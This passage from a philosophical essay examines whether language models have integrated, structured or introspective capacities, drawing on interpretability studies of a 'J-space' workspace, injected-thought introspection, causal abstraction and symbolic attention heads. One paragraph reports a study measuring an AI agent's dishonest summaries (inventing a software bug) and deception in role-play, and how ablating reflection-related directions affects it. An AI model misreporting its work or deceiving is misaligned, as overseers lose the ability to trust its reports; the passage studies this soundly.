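Stich's own examples are a problem for a strict version of the view. Seeing depth and understanding grammar are clearly real capacities, yet both rely on states that barely interact with the rest of what we know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in opposite directions, even to someone who has just measured them.

A defender can reply that integration concerns the results of a process, not its workings. You have no access to the steps by which your brain computes depth, but you can describe how far away a chair is, reach for it, plan a path around it and wonder whether you are seeing it correctly. You may not be able to state the rule that "every child have studied" breaks, but you can notice the mistake, point it out and correct it. By this standard, perception and grammar are integrated.

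The reply doesn't cover blindsight, in which some people with damage to the visual part of the brain insist that they see nothing, yet correctly guess where an object is far more often than they would by chance. They have clearly kept some capacity to locate objects, even though they can't use it in most of the ways that sighted people can. So the integration requirement seems too strong for narrow skills. It is more plausible for reasoning and for tracking other people's beliefs, since there would be little point in working out what someone believes if you could never use the answer when dealing with them.

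### The Jacobian lens

To test a language model for integration, researchers first have to find internal states that many processes might share. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew on global workspace theory, which describes the brain as many specialised processes that work separately but can all use the contents of a small shared workspace. It is a theory of consciousness, but their experiments are about access and use, and they take no position on whether models feel anything.

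They started from reportability. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the internal states that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. The residual stream at layer ℓ and position t is a vector, h(ℓ, t). A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position t′. The shift is roughly proportional to the change, so it can be described by a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t).

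On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes the model's general readiness to talk about something with whatever the model happens to be doing with it there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts, which gave one matrix J(ℓ) for each layer. To read a state h, they multiply it by J(ℓ), normalise the result and apply W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last vector into a score for every token:

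scores = W · norm(J(ℓ)h)

The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the state tends, on average, to make the model say. Each token also has a direction at each layer, given by its row of W·J(ℓ). The "J-space" is the set of states that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounted for less than 10 percent of the variance in the model's internal vectors.

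The researchers designed the lens to find states that influence speech, so it is not very surprising that these states influence reports. It was much less predictable that they would have other effects.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the lens's list. When they replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby".

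The researchers also tested whether any trace of a concept inside the model would have worked as well. They built a vector for each concept by a different method and split it into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part carried only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. When they also held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

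The model also had some control over the J-space. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared on the lens's list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven". In both cases the model wrote only the sentence. A topic appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when the topic wasn't mentioned. Similarly, people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

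The experiments on silent reasoning come closest to Stich's test of inference. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal, which the prompt doesn't name. "Spider" appeared on the lens's list at the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

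Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed the number, and that the animal swap did not work just because the spider direction contained a little of the answer "8". The researchers repeated the test on 90 questions with vectors built without the lens. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when they held the J-space part fixed.

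The J-space also held plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was on the lens's list before the model began that line. Swapping "light" for "fight" in the J-space changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

### One state for many uses

If many processes share a state, correcting it once should correct all of them. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in prompts that asked for different facts about France, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the currency changed too, and concludes that all four answers depend on one shared state, since editing one of several separate copies would have changed only one answer. Evans expected something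 similar of a speaker with a single state for the name "John".

The wider results are more mixed. Gurnee and colleagues ran 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or represent them in a form the lens doesn't detect. The success of a single edit is therefore much stronger evidence of a single shared state for countries than for numbers.

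Other processes bypassed the J-space. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

The contrast was even clearer with line lengths. To continue a text with lines of roughly equal width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. While the model did this, no numbers appeared on the lens's list, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it ended the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it.

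Before anyone asks about the character count, it is like Stich's rules of grammar in that only one process uses it. Once a question makes it relevant, other processes can use it too. The integration view is therefore ambiguous, because "available" could mean that other processes can use a result now or that they could use it if the need arose. With people we usually mean the second. You still believe that Paris is in France while you are thinking about something else. By that standard the character count is integrated even before anyone asks about it.

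### Removing the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model still wrote fluently. In a set of fourteen tasks, it answered multiple-choice questions, classified sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before, even when they removed the directions over the widest band. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

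This fits the idea that the J-space serves flexible thought while automatic processing goes on without it, but the boundary isn't obvious. The model still did well on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, yet did badly on trivia questions where it had to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues suggest possibly defining automatic processing as whatever doesn't need the J-space. That would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses the J-space, and they acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. The experiments with Spanish and line lengths avoid this problem because the same information depended on the J-space for one question and not for another.

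Another experiment connects what a model reports with how it acts. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work to ask for them, but didn't train it to behave differently. They tested it without interruptions on summaries of work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-space directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. On a second test, of deception in role-play, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, and a similar removal raised it only to 0.23. So most of the first improvement depended on states that the model could also have put into words, but much of the second must have depended on something else.

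### How far the likeness to the human workspace goes

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with the workspace that they and others have proposed for the human brain. They exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team while writing the commentary, and the team ran some of the tests they suggested. They think the J-space functions much like the proposed brain workspace, because the model can report its contents, use one representation for many tasks and reason with it deliberately while routine processing continues elsewhere. They also see a similarity in wiring, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that the feed-forward parts of the network's middle layers amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, as one would expect if many processes read from those directions.

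One test they inspired was about restraint. A passage hinted at a country, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country.

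The J-space can hold about 25 active directions, whereas most estimates of human working memory are around three or four items, which seemed at first to be a large difference in capacity. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. A list of animals filled the J-space with animal words, including some that the model hadn't reached yet. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that many directions can together amount to a single idea.

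Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way in which something enters the human workspace. The Anthropic team blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the state stayed close to that for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. They accept this as a sign of all-or-nothing entry, but think it is still unclear whether the limits of the J-space resemble those of the human workspace.

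The theory of the human workspace also predicts special neurons with long-range connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Dehaene and Naccache regard this as an implementation detail that matters little to whether a machine can do what the workspace does. Another difference is that the brain sustains a thought through loops between its regions, whereas a transformer runs through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that having many layers, and feeding the model's output back in as input, may partly make up for the lack of such loops.

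Memory is probably the difference that matters most for integration. A conversation doesn't permanently change the model's connections, so whatever the model works out today is unavailable to it tomorrow unless someone supplies it again as text. Its results are therefore integrated across tasks but hardly at all across time.

Dehaene and Naccache also mention earlier work showing that a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it actually added them. People make up explanations of their own thinking too. If integration concerns only results, neither case counts against the capacity to add.

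### Who treated whom

The spider and France experiments swap one concept for another. But Stich was talking about beliefs, and many beliefs are about who did what to whom, which a set of concepts doesn't specify. If the J-space also recorded who did what, a single mechanism would have both the variable binding required by the structure view and the broad availability required by the integration view. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their lens only lists words and doesn't show how the concepts fit together.

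Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, looked for roles in the J-space of three smaller models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT). They used sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", varying the word order and the construction so that the role could not be inferred from either. They trained probes to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of a sentence, whether a given person was acting or being acted on.

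The probes were at least 97 percent accurate on the full residual stream in every model, and nearly as accurate, at 95 to 98 percent, after the J-space component was removed. On the J-space component alone, they were only 57 to 59 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were slightly more accurate on a random slice of the residual stream with the same number of dimensions.

These probes were trained and tested on the same pairs of professions. When Dawlah and colleagues instead tested them on a pair left out of training, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance for every part of the stream and for the stream as a whole. The high scores therefore show that role information is present, but not that the models represent "the one acting" in the same way regardless of who is acting.

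The measurement was also taken at the end of each sentence, before the question "Who treated someone?" These models read from left to right, so nothing in the text had yet indicated that the task would involve roles. In Claude, the length of a line entered the J-space only when the task required it. The same might be true of roles, so putting the question first would be a fairer test.

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change roles by pushing the internal state along a "role" direction. This shifted the answers in two of the three models, but it didn't change which person the model bound to which role any more than control pushes did. This is weak evidence, because their check on the editing method failed. They tried to swap one person for another, much as Gurnee and colleagues had swapped soccer for rugby, and the swap had almost no effect in any of the three models. Their edits may have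 been too weak, since they edited a single layer and Gurnee and colleagues had edited a band of layers.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active J-space directions at the word for the person in question cut accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent, while accuracy on a simpler question about the same people stayed at 92 percent. The J-space therefore contributes something to binding in this model, even though a probe can barely read roles from it. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on the simpler question also fell, so the damage wasn't specific to roles.

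This makes it doubtful that the J-space, as the lens measures it, satisfies both criteria by itself, but it doesn't show that the models fail either one. Before any intervention, they answered 79 to 99 percent of the questions about roles correctly, so information about who did what must have reached the answer somehow. A system could track roles in one place and share the results through another. But the workspace experiments alone aren't enough to credit a model with structured thought, since they mostly show that single concepts are widely available.

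### Four conditions for introspection

For one capacity, researchers have written down in advance what the mechanism must be like. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that a model shows introspective awareness if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that says it is a transformer may be right only because its training taught it to say so.
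- Internality: the influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and infers that it must be thinking about the sea, doesn't qualify.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, and doesn't merely turn the state into words. If stimulating some neurons makes a model say "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything about itself.

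Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. To make a "thought", he recorded a model's internal state when he asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average state for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. He counted a success only if, before mentioning the word, the model said it had noticed something, so it couldn't have learned of the injection by reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to notice one. Injecting the same thoughts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make the model say yes more often.

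This is good evidence that the first three conditions were met in the successful trials. Lindsey says he hasn't directly demonstrated the fourth. He argues for it on the grounds that an impulse to say "dust" isn't enough for the model to answer whether anything unusual is going on, so it must first have registered something unusual.

In a related experiment, he forced the model to answer "bread" where it made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident, but it often said it had meant to when he injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the answer. This injection worked best a little over halfway through the network, whereas the detection of thoughts had worked best about two-thirds of the way through. The models may therefore have several narrow mechanisms for introspection instead of a general one.

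The workspace experiments offer some evidence that Sonnet 4.5's reports of injected concepts depend heavily on the same relay that serves the rest of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1 percent of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at passing J-space content between positions. Disabling these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling the same number of random heads didn't reduce it. In ordinary text, disabling the identified heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions.

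Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced such reports through three smaller models, using Lindsey's conditions as their standard. They showed each model ten labelled words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't infer the injection from its own earlier output. On average, the three models identified the right position 54, 44 and 66 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing among the positions. These figures aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. When the labels were digits in shuffled order and nothing was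 injected, one model answered "none" only 13 percent of the time.

Random vectors of the same size didn't work, and neither did replacing one of the words with the word for the concept, so the models were not just detecting a large disturbance or an odd word in the list.

Zou and colleagues found that a set of 32 "gate" attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change at all, and that one or two "router" heads in a later layer affected which position it named. They set the gate heads to the outputs they had produced during an injection at one position, and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model mostly stopped reporting a position, even though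 the router heads still supplied one.

Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence for the fourth condition, because the information about the position doesn't turn straight into an answer. It doesn't, but a burglar alarm with a sensor in each of ten rooms and a master switch has the same two parts, and nobody thinks the alarm represents its own state as a state of itself. On the integration view, it also matters what else these heads do. They kept working when the researchers changed the labels from digits to letters or words, but the task was always to find the altered position. The researchers leave open whether the gate heads also contribute when a model describes its internal state freely, or without being asked.

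## When a network can be said to carry out an algorithm

Zou and colleagues' gate and router heads amount to a small two-step algorithm. If the right performance is enough for having a capacity, it doesn't matter whether this description is correct. The other four views all depend on descriptions like it, because a network can process structure, or reach its answers by the steps people use, only if there is a fact about which steps it takes.

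There is an old argument in philosophy that such facts come too cheaply to be worth anything, because even a rock runs every program.

### Rocks, walls and programs

The argument comes from Putnam, who had by then turned against the functionalism he helped to found. Chalmers (1996) sets it out and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states in any one minute differ from its states in all the others. If "A" stands for any state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and "B" for any state during the other three, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. The same method works for any other sequence. John Searle similarly claimed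 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, notes that on this argument a person and a rock would have the same functional organisation.

Putnam accepted that a rock can't run a program that responds to inputs. But he argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs runs every program with those inputs and outputs. If so, functionalism would reduce to the view that the right performance is enough for having a cognitive capacity.

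Chalmers replies that Putnam matched only a single run. To carry out a program, a system must also be one that would move from the state for A to the state for B however it had reached the first state. The same must hold for states that never come up on this run. The rock fails this test because, if a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that the mapping doesn't cover.

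In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies with a weaker claim, that over a finite period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one run. This may have implications for mental states in general, but it seems to matter little for capacities, since a capacity includes what a system would do in cases that haven't come up.

Chalmers himself found a worse problem, which is that satisfying the counterfactuals isn't enough. Suppose one program prints 0 whatever number you type, and another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. A machine could run the first program and also keep a record of everything you type. Each history of inputs would leave it in a different state, so we could label each state with the stage that the prime-testing program would have reached. (The full construction also needs a dial with many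 positions, to cover stages that no input would lead to.) Under this labeling, every counterfactual is true of the machine, even though nothing in it tests for primes.

So Chalmers adds that a program's state must have several parts, each matching a separate region of the machine and able to vary independently of the others. This excludes nearly all the cheats. One remaining cheat is a machine in which every part records the state of every other part. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after a hundred steps. No such machine could exist for long, but Chalmers thinks even if one did, it wouldn't be running the program. He leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

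### Making the same change twice

Researchers can create counterfactual situations in a neural network instead of imagining them. Causal abstraction uses this to test whether the network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, map each variable to a part of the network, make the same change to a variable and its matching part, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always agree, the network carries out the algorithm under that mapping.

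Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores S at some location L, and then adds z. Given (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. In the algorithm's run on (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we put that 9 into the algorithm's run on (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. To make the same change in the network, we run it on (4, 5, 6), copy the state at L and paste it into the run on (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, this interchange intervention will also produce 12.

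One successful swap may not show which sum L holds. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the network would also answer 12 if L held y + z or x + z. Copying from (2, 4, 7) instead would give a different answer for each sum, because the differences are then 1, 2 and 4.

| What the network reads from L | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer to (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (2, 4, 7) |
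|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| x alone | 9 | 7 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| The whole total | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report how often the network and the algorithm agree. This score is called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[N(b; L ← s) = A(b; S ← s)]

Here D is a set of input pairs, each made up of a base b and a source s, and the sum runs over all the pairs. N(b; L ← s) is the network's output on b when L is set to the value it takes on s, and A(b; S ← s) is the algorithm's output on b after the matching change to S. The term in brackets is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If L holds y + z, the network outputs 12 after both swaps in the table. The algorithm that starts with x + y outputs 12 and 9, so its IIA on these two pairs is 0.5.

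In real networks, often no set of neurons holds only S, because each neuron contributes to several variables. The usual remedy is distributed alignment search, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). An invertible function φ, called an alignment map, turns the network's state into new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates, then apply the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary state. In this method φ is a rotation, and training adjusts it so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible.

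Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this to GPT-2 Small after training it to add three numbers perfectly. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers fitted better than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, probably because the model reads from left to right, but none of the three fitted well. The model seemed to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

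A hypothesis whose only variable was the total had a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every layer, even the early ones, where the model hadn't added anything yet. If the state copied from one run to another carries all three numbers, the model can still add them in later layers and produce their total. A perfect IIA is therefore little evidence that the model carries out an algorithm unless the algorithm specifies some intermediate steps.

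### When the mapping does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, given four assumptions. There must be countably many possible inputs, as there are with text. Different inputs must lead to different states at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

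This works for roughly the same reason as Chalmers's machine with a record of its inputs. If every input leaves a different state, the state identifies the input, and a complicated enough φ can extract whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the inverse of φ only has to supply a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and we have assumed that such a state exists. The mapping then performs the computation that we were attributing to the network.

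The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used stories like the one about John and Mary, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With flexible non-linear maps, this algorithm reached an IIA of 100 percent on untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were still random, at every size they tried. Rotations, by contrast, came close to a perfect fit in the largest model, which had 410 million parameters, only once it had been fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

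The mappings with perfect scores had low IIA when the researchers tested them on names not used in the fitting. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a learned mapping will work on new ones.

### Many fits in one small network

Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. You can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

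The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, they found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with what the neurons did. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that matched them. Both algorithms fitted with perfect IIA, with a total of 159 such mappings between them.

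This network was not unusual, since fewer than 2 percent of the networks trained in the study had exactly one such mapping. The number of interpretations rose steeply with network size and fell when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once. This suggests that networks trained on more tasks allow fewer competing interpretations, though nobody knows whether this holds for language models.

How much this matters depends on what the rival accounts disagree about. Some locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) similarly argues that exact agreement under intervention doesn't determine where a network represents each variable. Someone who wants to know whether a network can compute XOR doesn't need to know where it does so, or which of two equivalent formulas it uses. Chalmers also accepts that one system can run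 several programs at once, and sees a problem only if every system runs every program.

If a general rule and a stored list of answers fitted a network equally well, that would be much more serious, since most of the views treat the two differently. We can't test whether this happens with XOR, because with only four combinations of inputs, a rule hardly differs from a list.

### Four repairs

The most popular repair is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The layers of a network begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so later parts of the network can easily pick out information that lies along a direction. But Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, mention small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate, with a symbol's position given by the size of a vector. If we allowed only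 linear maps, we would have to deny that these networks have variables they in fact use. The restriction is a reasonable assumption about how networks usually work, but it becomes a mere convention if we keep it against the evidence.

It also allows some false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, on which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" but "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". Pythia-1b doesn't follow it either. But the model has one direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. The researchers' linear map can create a link between these directions, so that swapping the "gender" value changes the verb as the false rule predicts.

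The same thing happened with a much more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B has a variable for carrying the one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the absent carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found a "carry" that behaved this way in most cases. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions this "carry" relied on, the model still got 98.8 percent of the sums right, down from 99.1 percent.

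That suggests a better repair, which is to ask whether the network itself uses the information. This repair is principled because we want to know how the network gets its answers, and a state it doesn't rely on is not part of that explanation, however well we can steer the network with it. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a state to represent something: it must carry the information, the network must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. Suppose a network outputs 13 for 4 + 5 + 3, and the state at L is the one it normally has when the first two numbers add up to 10. We can then reasonably say that the network misrepresented the first sum, and this explains the mistake.

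In practice, it is hard to establish whether a network uses a particular part. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges, so a small drop in accuracy after removing one doesn't prove that the network wasn't using it. A large drop can also mislead, for the reason Davies's nutrient example illustrated.

Testing on new inputs is also principled, at least for capacities, because an algorithm meant to explain a capacity has to fit cases that weren't used to find the mapping. The non-linear maps for random models failed this test when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues report work by Huang and others in which locating a model's variables helped predict whether the model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They treat generalization as a mark of a good explanation, not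 as a condition for carrying out an algorithm. That seems fine for their purposes, but someone who cites the algorithm as evidence of a capacity needs the mapping to generalize.

Researchers have to choose how new the inputs must be. The test isn't enough by itself, because the false "carry" also worked on sums the researchers had held back.

Simplicity is the weakest of the four. It might mean the simplest algorithm, the smallest circuit or the least complicated mapping, and these can conflict. A more complicated mapping often fits better, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more node, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on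 Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) leaves parsimony to future work. Simple algorithms tend to predict new cases better, which is a good reason to try them first. But then the reason to accept an algorithm is that it predicts well, and any particular measure of simplicity is largely a convention.

### Which mappings each view should accept

The claim "this model has variables" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which mappings count. Geiger, Harding and Icard define carrying out an algorithm relative to a class of permitted mappings. Once the class is fixed, whether the algorithm fits is a matter of fact, and two people who disagree about a model may have different classes in mind.

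Functionalists have the most reason to restrict which mappings count. If any mapping is allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that a network with the right outputs carries out every algorithm for its task, and functionalism collapses into the performance view after all, as in Putnam's argument. Functionalists can accept strange mappings, including non-linear ones, but they should insist that the network uses the mapped states.

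Those who think the mechanism must work on structure need the mapping to stay the same when the fillers change. A mapping that must be relearned for each set of names is not evidence of a variable that any name could fill. This view doesn't require the mapping to be linear.

Anyone who requires a network to resemble people should use the same class of mappings for brains and networks, since a looser standard for either would make a resemblance too easy to find. Neuroscientists also often use linear mappings, but some consider them too permissive and others too restrictive.

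On the integration view, a form of information matters if the network's other processes can read it. The Jacobian lens is a linear tool, so it can miss information that those processes read nonlinearly.

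## Evidence that networks form abstract variables and roles

If a network has a variable that anything can fill, the variable should still work when the fillers are nonsense. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this with a written version of the task that Marcus gave to seven-month-olds. They mostly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. One prompt had two complete lines, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by an unfinished third, "ks ixe". In the complete lines the third item repeats the first, a pattern called ABA, so the right continuation is "ks". Other prompts used an ABB pattern, in which the third item repeats the second.

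After two examples, Llama continued 95 percent of the prompts correctly. The items were random tokens from its vocabulary, so it couldn't have relied on having seen "ks" follow "ixe" in its training text. But correct answers alone don't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to A and B.

### From tokens to variables and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention heads. This is how the prompt about "ks" would go through them:

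- Symbol abstraction heads work in the early layers. At the second "iac", they compare it with the two items before it and find a match in first place. They then copy the position of the match instead of the matching token, so the result amounts to "same as the first item". This is the variable A. At the second "ptest" they arrive at the same A, though the two tokens have nothing in common.
- Symbolic induction heads work in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. They look up how the two finished lines ended, find A both times and predict another A.
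- Retrieval heads work in the later layers. They use A to find the first item of the unfinished line, "ks", and copy it to the output.

The middle layers would make the same prediction if the unfinished line contained any other two tokens. The last stage depends on variable binding, since the model must have linked A to "ks" in this line. Yang and colleagues assume that it has, and rely on other researchers' work to explain how it might do so.

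### Telling a role from its filler

A head that is active at "iac" might represent the variable A or just the token "iac". To distinguish these possibilities, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same token plays different roles.

| Prompt | Finished lines | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

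Both prompts have the same answer, and their finished lines end in the same tokens. The researchers ran the model on the ABB prompt, copied a head's output at the ends of the finished lines, and pasted it into the run on the ABA prompt. If the output held only the token, nothing should change. If it held the variable, the model should treat the ABA prompt as ABB and move towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

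Some heads in the early layers had this effect. Swaps at the end of the whole prompt had the same effect in the middle layers, where the symbolic induction heads should be. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers instead kept the rule the same and exchanged "ks" and "ixe" in the unfinished line. In later layers, these swaps changed which token the model favoured. The scores measure how far a swap shifted the model's preference between the two answers, not how often it changed the answer. The effect of any single head was modest.

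Removing the heads had a much larger effect. Llama has 5,120 attention heads. When the researchers removed heads from any of the three groups, starting with the highest-scoring, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to lower the probability as much. Ablation alone would not rule out that these heads only supply something the task needs, like the nutrients in Davies's example. The swaps make that unlikely for the first two groups, since a general supply would not be expected to push the model from "ks" towards "ixe".

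Yang and colleagues trained a simple probe to tell A from B in the heads' outputs on one set of tokens. When they tested it on a completely different set, it was right more than 98 percent of the time, so the outputs include a representation of A that stays the same when the tokens change. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs also contain traces of the particular tokens. The difference between A and B was less clear on prompts that the model got wrong.

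The researchers looked for the same heads in twelve other models. All except those in the old GPT-2 family had all three kinds of head and were nearly perfect at the task when given ten examples. The GPT-2 models did badly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads.

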